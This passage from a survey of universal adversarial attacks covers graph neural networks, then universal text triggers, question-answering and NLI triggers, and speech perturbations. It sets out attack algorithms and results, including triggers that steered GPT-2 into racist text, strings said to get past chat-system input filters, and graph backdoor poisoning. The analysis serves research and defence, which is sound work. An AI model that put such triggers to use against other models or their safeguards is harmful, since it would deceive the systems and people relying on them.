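The closest is GOttack, in which Alom and colleagues fix the kind of node to link to instead of the nodes themselves. They describe each node by its positions in the five-node subgraphs that contain it. One group of nodes is mostly on the periphery of the graph, three or four links from the far end of such a subgraph, and they noticed that existing attacks often choose these nodes. On Pol.Blogs, the group makes up 9% of nodes but received 97.5% of Nettack's first links, and on Cora it makes up 24% of nodes and received 77%. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. On PubMed, another citation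 network, the figures are 20% and 25%, and on the social network BlogCatalog the group received a slightly smaller share of the links than its share of the nodes.

GOttack considers only this group as candidates, which narrows the search to about 23% of nodes, and then uses gradients to pick the best candidate for each victim. Its rule for narrowing the candidates is universal, but it chooses the links separately for each victim. GOttack is also a poisoning attack, whereas GUA is an evasion attack.

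Alom and colleagues report that, with one changed link, GOttack had the highest median error rate across 15 tests, at 52.1%, followed by Nettack at 47.0%. Another attack, SGA, had a slightly higher mean error rate than GOttack, 46.3% compared with 45.9%. The main benefit of the rule is speed, since GOttack took little more than half as long as Nettack on BlogCatalog.

*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also uses a few chosen nodes, but it changes their features and leaves all links alone, so that the GNN misclassifies their neighbours. The attacker doesn't know the model and uses a simpler network as a stand-in. She may choose only nodes with few links, because accounts with many links, such as a celebrity's, are hard to take over. Each chosen node affects only the nodes near it, so it can't serve as an anchor for every victim in the graph. *GAIM* requires all the changes to a node's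 features to push its neighbours toward the same wrong class, because changes that push toward different classes would weaken each other. The same principle emerged from GUA's search.

Other attacks are designed to carry over between models or tasks. Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2023) introduced TANDIS in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*. It distorts the neighbourhoods of chosen victim nodes without requiring knowledge of the model or task the graph will be used for. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) describes its attack, BadGraph, as universal because it works on both GNNs and language models that read the text attached to each node. *GUARD* (2022) adapts GUA's idea for defence by computing one fixed set of suspicious nodes and removing their links to any node that needs protection.

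## Universal attacks on graphs by adding new nodes

An attacker can use GUA only if she can take over the accounts its search selects. Many platforms guard their existing records but let anyone open a new account, so adding nodes to the graph may be easier than taking over existing ones. Zang and colleagues give this as a reason for developing GUAP, their successor to GUA. One of their examples is a criminal in a financial network who hides from the model by dealing with honest customers.

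An injected node can influence a victim only through links, so on a network where users have to accept friend requests, everyone the attacker wants to link to must accept her request. The attack is easiest when the victim is an account of her own that she wants the model to classify as honest.

### Injected nodes behind a few anchors

*A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (Dai, Zhu and Luo, 2020) presents TUA, an attack that uses both existing and new nodes. The attacker controls a few existing nodes of the target class, called anchors, and attaches two new nodes to each. To attack a victim node, the attacker links it to the anchors.

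The injected nodes have no link to the victim, but a two-layer GCN still passes their features on to it. The first layer mixes the features of an injected node $f$ into its anchor $a$, and the second mixes the anchor into the victim $v$. Without the ReLU step, the weight of this path is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_a}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_a\tilde d_f}}=\frac{1}{\tilde d_a\sqrt{\tilde d_v\tilde d_f}} .$$

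Suppose the victim, its neighbours and three anchors all had four links before the attack. Afterwards $\tilde d_v=8$, $\tilde d_a=8$ and $\tilde d_f=2$, so each injected node has a weight of 1/32. Six of them have a combined weight of 0.19, slightly more than the 0.16 for the victim's own features, because each injected node has only one link.

The attacker then has to choose the features of the injected nodes, such as the words in a fake paper. For a node $v$ linked to the anchors, Dai and colleagues compute

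$$\mathcal F(v)=Z_{v,\,\text{target}}-Z_{v,\,\text{current}},$$

the probability of the target class minus that of the class the GCN currently assigns. This is negative until the node moves to the target class and zero afterwards, so the search concentrates on nodes that still resist. It works as follows:

1. Pick 20 random training nodes from outside the target class.
2. Start with no features on any injected node.
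3. Link each training node to the anchors in turn, and compute how the sum of $\mathcal F$ responds to every feature of every injected node.
4. Switch on the feature with the largest gradient, skipping any that are already on.
5. Return to step 3 until 25 features are on.

With six injected nodes, each fake paper has about four words. The search is greedy and never switches a feature off once it is on. The attacker can compute the gradients on just the part of the graph within two links, which made the computation 30 to 59 times faster on the three graphs tested.

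Dai and colleagues picked the anchors at random from each class and repeated the attack for all 16 classes across three citation networks. The table shows their success rates averaged over each network's classes.

| Network | 1 anchor | 2 anchors | 3 anchors | 4 anchors | Lowest and highest class, 3 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 48.8% | 74.7% | 84.3% | 88.3% | 54.6%, 95.1% |
| Citeseer | 47.7% | 66.9% | 77.0% | 82.8% | 57.7%, 99.6% |
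| PubMed | 73.3% | 86.2% | 90.5% | 92.6% | 85.5%, 97.6% |

With three anchors and six injected nodes, the average success rate over all 16 classes is 83%, but the rates for individual classes range from 54.6% to 99.6%. For one class in Citeseer, a single anchor was enough to attract 98.3% of victims. The choice of training nodes doesn't explain these differences, since repeating the search with other random sets of 20 gave a standard deviation of at most 3.8 points. Dai and colleagues don't offer another explanation.

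They define a success as a test node that the GCN misclassifies, which would include nodes it got wrong before the attack. But they probably counted only the nodes that moved to the target class, because a GCN misclassifies about 30% of Citeseer nodes without any attack, yet with one anchor the success rate for three of the six classes was only 17% to 28%. They also excluded nodes of the target class from the test, which makes sense for a targeted attack but raises the rate compared with a test on all nodes.

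The experiments don't test the same anchors without the injected nodes, so they don't directly show how much those fake papers add. As a rough comparison, about eight random nodes of one class fooled the GCN on 62.6% of Cora nodes in the GUA baselines. Three such nodes would presumably do worse, so the injected features probably account for a good part of TUA's success.

### A patch made entirely of new nodes

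GUAP needs no existing accounts at all. The attacker adds $m$ nodes to a graph of $n$ nodes, which gives the adjacency and feature matrices

$$A_{\text{new}}=\begin{bmatrix}A & C\\ C^{\top} & B\end{bmatrix},\qquad X_{\text{new}}=\begin{bmatrix}X\\ X_{\text{patch}}\end{bmatrix}.$$

The block $A$ holds the original links, which do not change. $C$ holds the links between original and injected nodes, $B$ holds the links among the injected nodes, and $X_{\text{patch}}$ holds the injected nodes' features. To attack victim $i$, the attacker flips the victim's links to all $m$ injected nodes, which turns $A_{\text{new}}$ into $A'_{\text{new}}$.

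GUA only had to change the victim's label. GUAP also has to leave everyone else's label alone, because a general loss of accuracy might alert the operator. If $\hat l(A,X,i)$ is the label that the GCN gives node $i$, the two conditions are

$$\hat l(A'_{\text{new}},X_{\text{new}},i)\neq\hat l(A,X,i),\qquad \hat l(A'_{\text{new}},X_{\text{new}},j)=\hat l(A,X,j)\ \text{ for all } j\neq i .$$

Zang and colleagues generate the new nodes' features at random, drawing each one from a normal distribution fitted to that feature in the original nodes. If the feature can only be 0 or 1, they set it to 1 when the draw is at least 0.5. This roughly preserves the frequency of common words but not of rare ones, although they state that any word found in a share $p$ of papers appears in an injected paper with a probability of about $p$. For $p=10\%$, the probability is 9%. For $p=1\%$, the threshold is almost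 five standard deviations above the mean, and the word appears less than once in a million draws. Most of Cora's 1,433 words are probably rare, so the injected papers must contain very few words.

The attacker trains only the links in $B$ and $C$:

1. Start with no links to or among the injected nodes.
2. Take the next labelled training node, flip its links to the injected nodes, and check whether its class changes. If so, skip it.
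3. If not, take a DeepFool step on its links to the injected nodes. Then adjust the other links in $B$ and $C$ slightly to reduce the GCN's loss on the remaining training nodes. Repeat both parts until the class changes, up to 30 times.
4. Flip the training node's links back, shrink each injected node's list of links to a length of at most 10, and clip every entry to the range from 0 to 1.
5. After a full pass, round the entries to 0 or 1 and record the success rate. Keep the best result from 50 passes.

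As with GUA, clipping improves the attack, and without it the success rate on Cora fell from 91.4% to 82.2%. Using only a random 5% of the training nodes in each pass made training 20 times faster but reduced the rate on Cora to 80.0%.

### What the trained links contribute

Zang and colleagues compared GUAP with simpler versions of itself and with two other attacks, all with the same number of anchors or injected nodes. FGA, which chooses new links for each victim, could change at most that many links. An attack succeeds if the victim's label changes at all. The figure in brackets is the change in the GCN's overall accuracy, in percentage points.

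| Attack | Cora (29 nodes) | Citeseer (33 nodes) | Pol.Blogs (45 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUAP | 91.4% (−0.1) | 85.0% (−0.2) | 51.1% (+0.4) |
| GUAP with new random features | 91.4% (0.0) | 85.0% (0.0) | 51.1% (+0.4) |
| GUAP with about as many links, placed at random | 58.3% (−0.8) | 62.7% (−0.9) | 20.0% (+0.3) |
| GUAP with half of all possible links, at random | 68.8% (−46.0) | 77.7% (−48.5) | 18.7% (−17.3) |
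| GUAP without trained links | 28.3% (0.0) | 25.0% (0.0) | 14.6% (+0.4) |
| GUA | 86.5% (−0.1) | 82.2% (−0.1) | 48.4% (+0.4) |
| FGA | 94.9% (−0.7) | 92.9% (−0.2) | 42.7% (−0.1) |

On Cora, trained links raise the success rate from 28% to 91%, and random links achieve less than half of that gain. Replacing the features after training makes no difference, and Zang and colleagues conclude that features matter much less than links. That is clearly right for random features, though swapping them is a weak test if the original and replacement features are both nearly empty. TUA shows that carefully chosen features can matter a great deal.

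A nearly empty node can still change a victim's label by passing on its neighbors' features. The GCN's first layer gives the injected node the features of the nodes it links to, and the second layer passes them to the victim. An injected node linked to many papers on one topic therefore resembles a paper on that topic. If GUAP's training produces links of this kind, the linked papers would mostly receive features typical of their own class, so the links would do them little harm. Zang and colleagues don't report the classes of the linked nodes, which would show whether this explanation is right.

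Random links pass a mixture of all classes to all nodes, which explains why accuracy collapses when there are many of them. The second aim of the training therefore matters for GUAP, whose injected nodes stay linked to many other nodes throughout. GUA preserves accuracy just as well without it because it rewires one victim and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

Other predictions can also change while accuracy stays nearly constant, because corrected predictions and new errors can cancel out. On Pol.Blogs, accuracy rose slightly, so at least a few other predictions must have changed.

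The number of links may also make GUAP's injected nodes easy to notice. A length limit of 10 still allows almost 400 links per injected node, while an average Cora paper has about four. Zang and colleagues note that a lower limit would make the new nodes look more ordinary, but they used 10 because it gave the highest success rate.

The GUAP paper states that the injected nodes make up 5% of the Pol.Blogs graph, but 45 nodes are only 3.7% of the graph's 1,222 nodes. In the experiments labelled 5%, GUAP's success rate was 53.2%, slightly higher than the 51.1% in the table.

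### Transfer to other models

The injected nodes trained on the GCN work almost as well on GAT, with success rates of 90.9% on Cora and 85.0% on Citeseer. On Pol.Blogs, the rate drops from 53.2% to 40.0%.

Zang and colleagues tested the two random-walk methods from the GUA experiments. On Cora, the attack changed 74.9% of node2vec's labels and 81.0% of DeepWalk's. GUAP is supposed to avoid a general failure of the model, but the patch reduced DeepWalk's overall accuracy by 41 points, so many of those DeepWalk labels had probably changed before the attacker flipped any victim's links.

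The attack did much worse on FastGCN and AS-GCN, which save time by using a sample of nodes at each layer instead of the whole graph. Success rates on these two models were 37% and 41% on Cora, and 31% and 35% on Citeseer. Zang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of injected nodes, which the sample often leaves out.

### GUA, TUA and GUAP compared

All three attacks are white-box, and each is universal only within the graph it was computed for, but they differ in what else the attacker needs. The table uses Cora, and the shares in the fourth row are for a victim with four neighbours, including itself.

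| | GUA | TUA | GUAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing nodes under the attacker's control | About 8, chosen by the search | 3, picked at random from the target class | None |
| Injected nodes | None | 6 | 29 |
| New links for each victim | About 8 | 3 | About 29 |
| Attacker's share of the victim's neighbourhood | 62% | 38% | 85% |
| Success | Any change of label | Probably only the target class | Any change of label |
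| Nodes in the test | All test nodes | Nodes outside the target class | All test nodes |
| Success rate | 84.2% | 84.3% | 91.4% |

GUA and TUA are tested on different nodes, so their seemingly equal success rates are not directly comparable. GUA succeeded 96.5% of the time on nodes outside its anchors' class. It could also choose its anchors freely, and therefore their class, while the figure for TUA is an average over all seven classes. As Dai and colleagues point out, GUA assumes that the attacker can take over any node in the graph. TUA needs three accounts of the right class, which is much easier to achieve.

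When GUA gets the same number of nodes, GUAP's lead over it shrinks to five points on Cora and about three on the other two graphs. GUAP's main benefit is that the attacker doesn't have to take over existing nodes. But each victim gains about 29 new neighbours, which an operator could notice more easily than the three it gains under TUA.

### Node injection since 2025

Recent injection attacks no longer need the model's parameters, but most also no longer produce a reusable patch. Many earlier black-box attacks trained a surrogate model and worked less well when it differed from the real one. Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem by querying the real model.

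| Attack | What the attacker computes | What she observes |
|---|---|---|
| QUGIA (2025) | A new node for each chosen victim and its neighbours | Class scores, over many queries |
| JANUS (2025) | A new node for each victim | The model's loss on the victim, over many queries |
| TIRBA (2026) | A new node for each victim | Class scores, over many queries |
| PEANUT (2026) | One set of nodes for the whole graph | The outputs for all nodes, in one query |

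*Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents QUGIA, which starts each injected node as a copy of the victim and links it to the victim and some of the victim's neighbours. It then changes a fixed number of features, keeping the combinations that bring the model closer to an error and more often trying features that have helped before. Because the new node still resembles its neighbours, defences that remove links between dissimilar nodes have trouble finding it.

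QUGIA aims to cause as many errors as possible across the graph. The measure that Liu and colleagues call accuracy is probably the share of previously correct predictions that remain correct after the attack, since it reaches 0.998 on Citeseer, where a GCN is right only about 70% of the time. When injected nodes equal 5% of the graph, QUGIA lowers this score to 0.815 on Cora, averaged over three undefended models. The best earlier attack lowers it to 0.898, even though Liu and colleagues gave the competing gradient-based attacks a surrogate with the same architecture as the real model.

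JANUS and TIRBA use reinforcement learning to attack one victim at a time, with a single new node and a single link. Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, train a generator whose reward is the increase in the model's loss on the victim. Further terms keep the features of each new node close to those of nodes near the victim and make the altered graph resemble the original. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, steer the features toward the average of the victim's second most probable class, which is usually the easiest one to reach. These are the error rates on a GCN:

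| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JANUS experiments: no attack | 19.1% | 25.1% | 21.9% |
| Best earlier attack | 39.1% | 50.3% | 73.4% |
| JANUS | 60.7% | 66.9% | 89.5% |
| TIRBA experiments: no attack | 19.8% | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Random new node | 23.7% | 37.0% | 62.8% |
| Best earlier attack | 48.0% | 58.6% | 81.2% |
| TIRBA | 63.8% | 74.0% | 88.8% |

These rates include the model's ordinary errors, unlike those for GUAP and GUA. Even so, both attacks cause errors on about 40% more of Cora's nodes with a single link, whereas GUAP adds about 29 links per victim. Tailoring the node to the victim makes each link far more effective, but the attacker has to query the model again for every new victim.

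The results on PubMed are less impressive than they look, because a random node already raises the error rate from 24% to 63%. PubMed's features are continuous, and a random node may have much larger values than a real one, so a single link can outweigh all the others. On Cora, where each feature records only whether a word is present, a random node raises the error rate by only four percentage points.

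Lan and Yuan present TIRBA as a method that optimises features and links together. In the experiments above, however, the injected node is allowed only one link, and the method always uses that link to connect it to the victim. The gains over earlier attacks must therefore come from better features.

JANUS also produces nodes that are harder to detect. On a graph of products, an outlier detector had an AUC of 0.90 for nodes from an earlier attack designed to be inconspicuous, but 0.48 for JANUS nodes, which is no better than guessing. Zhang, Pei and colleagues argue that natural-looking nodes also make the attack more successful. Its success rate on Citeseer fell from 66.9% to 43.2% without the two stealth components.

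### One query for the whole graph

Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, come closer to a universal attack, since the same injected nodes affect every prediction at once. Their derivation starts from a simplified two-layer GCN without ReLU, whose output is $Z=S^2X\Theta$. Here $S$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $\Theta$ holds the learned weights. If the injected nodes have no features and $S_v$ holds their links to the original nodes, the output changes by

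$$Z_p-Z=S_vS_v^{\top}X\Theta .$$

This describes the relay effect exactly. $S_v^{\top}$ collects information from the original nodes into the injected ones, and $S_v$ sends it back out. The attacker wants the largest change for a given budget $\Delta$ and doesn't know $X\Theta$, so she puts the observed output $Z$ in its place:

$$\max_{\|S_v\|_F\le\Delta}\ \|S_vS_v^{\top}Z\|_F^2,\qquad S_v^*=\Delta\,u_1v^{\top}.$$

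The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The vector $u_1$ is the main eigenvector of $ZZ^{\top}$ and has one entry for each original node, while $v$ is any unit vector. The attacker needs one query to get $Z$ and one eigenvector calculation to get $u_1$. She then links every injected node to the original nodes in proportion to $u_1$, after removing negative weights.

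On Cora, PEANUT reduced the accuracy of the simplified GCN from 86.9% to 45.3%, a drop of 42 points, when the injected nodes equaled 5% of the graph. The best of four earlier injection attacks caused a drop of 28 points, but links with random weights caused a drop of 33. When the injected nodes equaled 1% of the graph, PEANUT and the random links each lowered accuracy by less than one point. Using the eigenvector makes the attack stronger, but most of the damage comes from being allowed to create weighted links.

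The way Kohli and Sikdar measure the budget explains much of this. They limit the sum of squared link weights, so small weights use very little of the budget. For 135 injected nodes on Cora, the budget corresponds to about 625 ordinary links. Spread evenly over all pairs of injected and original nodes, the same budget gives each pair a weight of about 0.04, for a total weight of roughly 15,000. Each original node then receives a total weight of 5.6 from the injected nodes, more than its four or so real links provide.

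Kohli and Sikdar acknowledge that the attack depends on the model accepting weighted links without checking them. In a friendship or citation network, where a link either exists or doesn't, an operator could reject weighted links. Road networks do use weights, but in the pair's traffic prediction tests, a simple rule based on each node's number of links usually caused larger errors than PEANUT did.

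PEANUT also lacks GUAP's ability to target one account and leave the rest alone, and an operator is likely to notice when a model's accuracy halves.

### Reusable subgraphs that need poisoned training data

Some backdoor attacks also attach a small, reusable group of nodes to any victim, so they can look just like GUAP. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, Liu and Li (2025) build a pool of such groups, called triggers. They sample many small subgraphs around nodes of the target class, cluster them, and keep a few representative subgraphs for further training. The attacker then attaches to each victim node the trigger whose features are most similar to that node's.

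As in other backdoor attacks, the attacker first poisons the training data, in this case by attaching triggers to some nodes and labelling those nodes with the target class. A trigger is designed to work on a model trained on the poisoned graph, whereas the success of GUAP and TUA is evidence of a weakness in ordinary GNNs.

Backdoor triggers can also fail to transfer between training methods, and the attacker may not know which method the victim will use. Liu and Li tested three existing attacks on PubMed. With ordinary supervised training, the triggers worked on 88% to 93% of nodes in a GAT. They worked on only 20% to 38% when the victim used prompt learning, which adapts a pre-trained network by learning small additions to its input. Liu and Li train their own triggers together with such additions to make the triggers work under both kinds of training.

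### From small citation networks to large graphs

Most of these results come from citation networks with a few thousand nodes. For an attack on one victim, the size of the graph may matter little, because a two-layer GCN uses only information from within two links of the victim. TUA's results support this, since three anchors and six injected nodes worked at least as well on PubMed as on Cora, even though PubMed has seven times as many nodes.

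The number of links per node matters more. PubMed's nodes average 4.5 neighbours, about as few as Cora's, so the result doesn't show how well the attack works on dense networks. On Pol.Blogs, where the average is 27, GUAP changed only about half of the labels with 45 injected nodes. With a single injected node, JANUS was also less effective on a denser network, raising the error rate by 42 points on Cora but by only 23 on Amazon Photo, where products average about 31 neighbours. A dense network can still be vulnerable if its features are continuous. On Wiki CS, which has continuous features and averages 37 neighbours per node, JANUS raised the error rate from 18% to 92%.

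An attack on a whole graph needs more nodes as the graph grows. The best evidence on a large graph comes from QUGIA's tests on arXiv, a citation network whose full version has about 169,000 papers. With 5% new nodes, the score fell to 0.778, slightly lower than on Cora, so the method seems to still work at that scale. But 5% of the full network is about 8,500 fake papers, compared with 135 for Cora.

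Other tests use only small graphs, though they appear to cover large ones. The graph that Zhang, Pei and colleagues call OGB-Products has 10,494 nodes, while the full dataset of that name has about 2.4 million.

Neither TUA nor GUAP has results on a graph larger than PubMed, and GUAP's largest test graph has 3,327 nodes. With $m$ injected nodes and $n$ original ones, the computation in each GUAP training step is proportional to $m(m+2n)$. If the injected nodes stay at 1% of the graph, each step takes about 3,900 times as much computation on the full arXiv network as on Cora. An attacker may not need to keep that percentage, though. If 29 new neighbours are enough to outweigh a typical victim's real ones, they should also be enough in a larger graph with equally few links per node, and the computation would then grow only in proportion to $n$. Neighbour sampling, which is common in models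 for large graphs, may be a more serious obstacle, since GUAP lost more than half of its success on the two sampling models even on Cora.

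## Universal attacks on text, sound, point clouds, tables and programs

A graph has no pixels, so GUA and GUAP build the patch out of nodes and links. Other kinds of data also need a substitute for pixels, and each has its own rules about which edits are valid. A photograph with some altered pixels is still a photograph, but altering a program may make it crash, and altering a sentence may change its meaning.

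| Data | Counterpart of the patch | What a valid edit has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A few words placed before any input | The meaning of the text and, ideally, its grammar |
| Sound | One faint signal added to any recording | The words that a listener hears |
| Point clouds | Extra points or a small extra shape | The object that a person would recognise |
| Program files | A short sequence of edits applied to any program | What the program does when it runs |
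| Tables | No established counterpart | Legal values in every column, and agreement between columns |

### Words in front of any text

The closest relative of the patch is the universal trigger, a short sequence of words that pushes a model toward a chosen output when it comes before any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, computed triggers for models that classify texts, answer questions and write. Like a patch, a trigger takes up a few positions, may contain anything, and leaves the rest of the input alone. (Backdoor attacks use the word "trigger" too, but here nobody has tampered with the training data.)

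The objective is the average loss over a set of texts:

$$\min_{t_{adv}}\ \mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal T}\big[\mathcal L(\tilde y,\ f(t_{adv};\,t))\big].$$

Here $t_{adv}$ is the trigger, $t$ is a text from the collection $\mathcal T$, the semicolon joins the two, and the loss $\mathcal L$ is low when the model $f$ outputs the target class $\tilde y$. Unlike the objective for the toaster sticker, this one doesn't average over positions or sizes, because the trigger always goes in the same place.

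The difficulty is that an attacker can't adjust a word slightly, as she can a pixel. There is no word that lies 1% of the way from "the" to "film". However, the model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the loss does have a gradient with respect to those numbers. Replacing the trigger's $i$-th word, with embedding $e_i$, by a word with embedding $e'$ changes the loss by approximately $(e'-e_i)^{\top}\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L$. Wallace and colleagues therefore look for

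$$\arg\min_{e'\in\mathcal V}\ (e'-e_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal L ,$$

where $\mathcal V$ contains the embeddings of all the words the model knows, and the gradient is an average over a batch of texts.

As an invented example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current word is at $(0.2,\,0.1)$ and the gradient is $(2,\,-1)$. A word at $(0.1,\,0.5)$ should change the loss by $-0.1\times2+0.4\times(-1)=-0.6$, and a word at $(0.6,\,0.3)$ by $+0.6$, so the first is the better choice. One gradient calculation is enough to score the whole vocabulary, whereas testing every word directly would require running the model once for each.

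This first-order estimate is reliable only for small moves, and the jump from one word to another may be large. The search therefore uses it to draw up a shortlist and then measures the real loss:

1. Choose the trigger's length and start with "the" in every position.
2. Put the trigger in front of each text in a batch and compute the average gradient for each trigger word.
3. Starting from the left, shortlist the words with the lowest estimated loss for the current position.
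4. Run the model with each shortlisted word, keep the few best sequences, and move on to the next position.
5. Repeat with new batches.

### Film reviews

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They banned words that express a sentiment, since putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would prove little. Their search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%.

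A longer trigger makes a stronger attack, as a larger patch does. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46% and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

The ban on sentiment words matters a great deal, as a more recent experiment shows. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, ran the same search on the same collection of reviews but let it choose any word. These are their results on positive reviews:

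| Trigger | How they chose it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.0% |
| "bad bad bad" | By hand | 37.8% |
| "pointless sooooo lifeless" | Random sampling, keeping triggers with a good loss | 11.3% |
| "sucks lifeless lifeless" | The search of Wallace and colleagues | 8.6% |

Random sampling comes within three points of the gradient search, though the gap is wider for negative reviews (20.3% compared with 9.3%). More importantly, a review that opens with "pointless sooooo lifeless" contains a negative opinion, and a person might well call it negative. Much of the drop therefore occurs because the model correctly treats these words as negative. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is much better evidence of a weakness because it expresses no opinion.

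Nonsensical triggers are easy to notice, so several researchers have looked for more natural ones. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that fool classifiers and still look natural to people. Arockiaraj and colleagues accept only words that fit a common grammatical pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also penalise perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sequence is according to the language model GPT-2. Their search produced phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and the best triggers cut accuracy to 4% on positive reviews and 12% on negative ones. These phrases are more fluent, but they are less valid as attacks because they are plain insults or praise. Retraining the model on texts with triggers raised its accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%.

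### Does one sentence follow from another?

The strongest results come from natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues placed a single trigger word in front of the hypothesis. They computed the trigger words on two models, ESIM and DA, and tested whether they also worked on a third, DA-ELMo. The table shows accuracy without a trigger and the average accuracy with the five best triggers for each true label.

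| True label | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (held back) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.0% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

Adding the word "nobody" to the front of the entailment examples made DA classify 99.43% of them as contradictions. The attack also transferred almost perfectly to other models on these examples, which image patches rarely do.

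Both facts have a simple explanation in the training data. The people who wrote contradictory hypotheses for this dataset, SNLI, used some words far more often than others. Wallace and colleagues measured the association between a word $w$ and a label $c$ by pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" had the highest score of all. They then skipped the search and simply took high-scoring words for contradiction. With "no", "tv" or "naked" in front, DA's accuracy on entailment examples fell to between 1.5% and 3.8%. An attacker who has the training data can thus do nearly as well by counting words, without any access to the model. Every model trained on SNLI can learn the same shortcuts, so it makes sense that the attack transfers.

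It was much harder to make the models misclassify contradictions. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because the models predict entailment when the hypothesis repeats many words of the premise, and one fixed word can't create that overlap for every pair.

Part of the difference may also be legitimate, because an extra word can easily stop a hypothesis from following from its premise but can hardly make a false one follow. For example, "A man is outdoors" follows from "A man plays the guitar in a park". "Nobody a man is outdoors" is garbled, but a person who had to label it might reasonably choose "contradiction". The errors caused by "championship" are harder to excuse, since the word isn't a negation and still brought accuracy below 1% on all three models. But it does add something that the premise doesn't mention, which could justify the label "neutral".

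*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) tested for this problem in a model that checks claims against evidence. The most effective trigger cut the model's F1 score to 0.014 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but it also reversed the meaning of the claims. When the search had to keep each claim similar in meaning to the original, similarity improved for five of the six pairs of labels, but the triggers fooled the model less. Success rates for text triggers are therefore hard to interpret unless someone has checked that the correct answer stayed the same.

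### Planting an answer

Question answering avoids much of this difficulty, because the right answer usually stays in the paragraph. The BiDAF model answers a question by selecting a span of words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues put a trigger in front of every paragraph. The trigger contained a chosen answer, such as "new york", surrounded by words that the search could choose freely. An attack counted as a success only if the model returned exactly the chosen answer, which it did for 48.3% of "who" questions, 46.7% of "where" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 31.6% of "why" questions. Inserting the answer alone worked much less well.

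The attacker can even change the answer afterwards. Swapping "new york" for "los angeles" and keeping the other words raised the success rate slightly, to 49.2%. In another test, the model saw only the first word of each question ("who?", "when?" or "where?"), and the triggers succeeded every time. This suggests that BiDAF relies heavily on finding a phrase of the right type in the right surroundings. As with the toaster sticker, the model can give only one answer, and it picks the planted phrase over the real one.

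A trigger's position matters less than that of an image patch made for one location, which can fail when it moves by a pixel. The "why" trigger was made for the start of a paragraph but did better at the end, with a success rate of 37.4%. Triggers transferred unevenly to other models. The "who" trigger worked on 21.9% of questions for QANet and on 4.2% for a version of BiDAF with different embeddings.

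Triggers can also steer models that generate text. Wallace and colleagues computed a trigger on the smallest version of GPT-2 that led to explicitly racist text in 63% of 100 samples. The same trigger did so in 58% of samples from a larger version. Universal strings can also get past the safeguards of current chat systems, such as the input filter that *TROPT* (2026) uses as a test case.

### One signal for every recording

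Sound is closer to images, since a recording is a long list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. She also has a stronger reason to want a universal attack, because she can't compute a separate change for each sentence until she has the recording, and by then the speaker has finished.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019) looked for a single faint signal that makes a speech recogniser transcribe speech incorrectly. The signal runs through the whole recording, so it is a universal perturbation and not strictly a patch.

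A transcription can be slightly wrong, so they had to decide how large an error counts. They use the character error rate,

$$\mathrm{CER}(y,y')=\frac{\text{number of character edits that turn } y \text{ into } y'}{\text{length of } y},$$

and count a success when it exceeds 0.5. Writing "test sentense" for "test sentence" takes one edit in 13 characters, a rate of 0.08, which is far too little.

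The search follows the loop that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for images, adding to the current signal $v$ whenever it fails on a recording. DeepFool can't supply the addition, because the recogniser makes a decision for each short frame of sound and not one decision for the whole recording. Neekhara and colleagues take repeated gradient steps to minimise

$$J(r)=c\,\|r\|^2-\mathrm{CTC}\big(f(x_i+v+r),\,C(x_i)\big)$$

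instead. Here $r$ is the addition, $x_i$ is the recording, $C(x_i)$ is its original transcription, and CTC is the usual training loss for speech recognisers, which is low when the output $f$ matches that transcription. Subtracting it rewards errors, and the weight $c$ keeps the addition small.

The signal was trained against Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser on 5,000 recordings and tested on new recordings from the same collection. It was also tested on another recogniser, based on WaveNet. Its loudness is measured relative to the speech.

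| Largest change to a sample | Loudness | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56.1% | – |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% |

At −32 dB, the signal's peak is about one fortieth of the speech's. Neekhara and colleagues compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The average error rate at this level was 1.11, so turning the original text into the new one took more edits than the original had characters.

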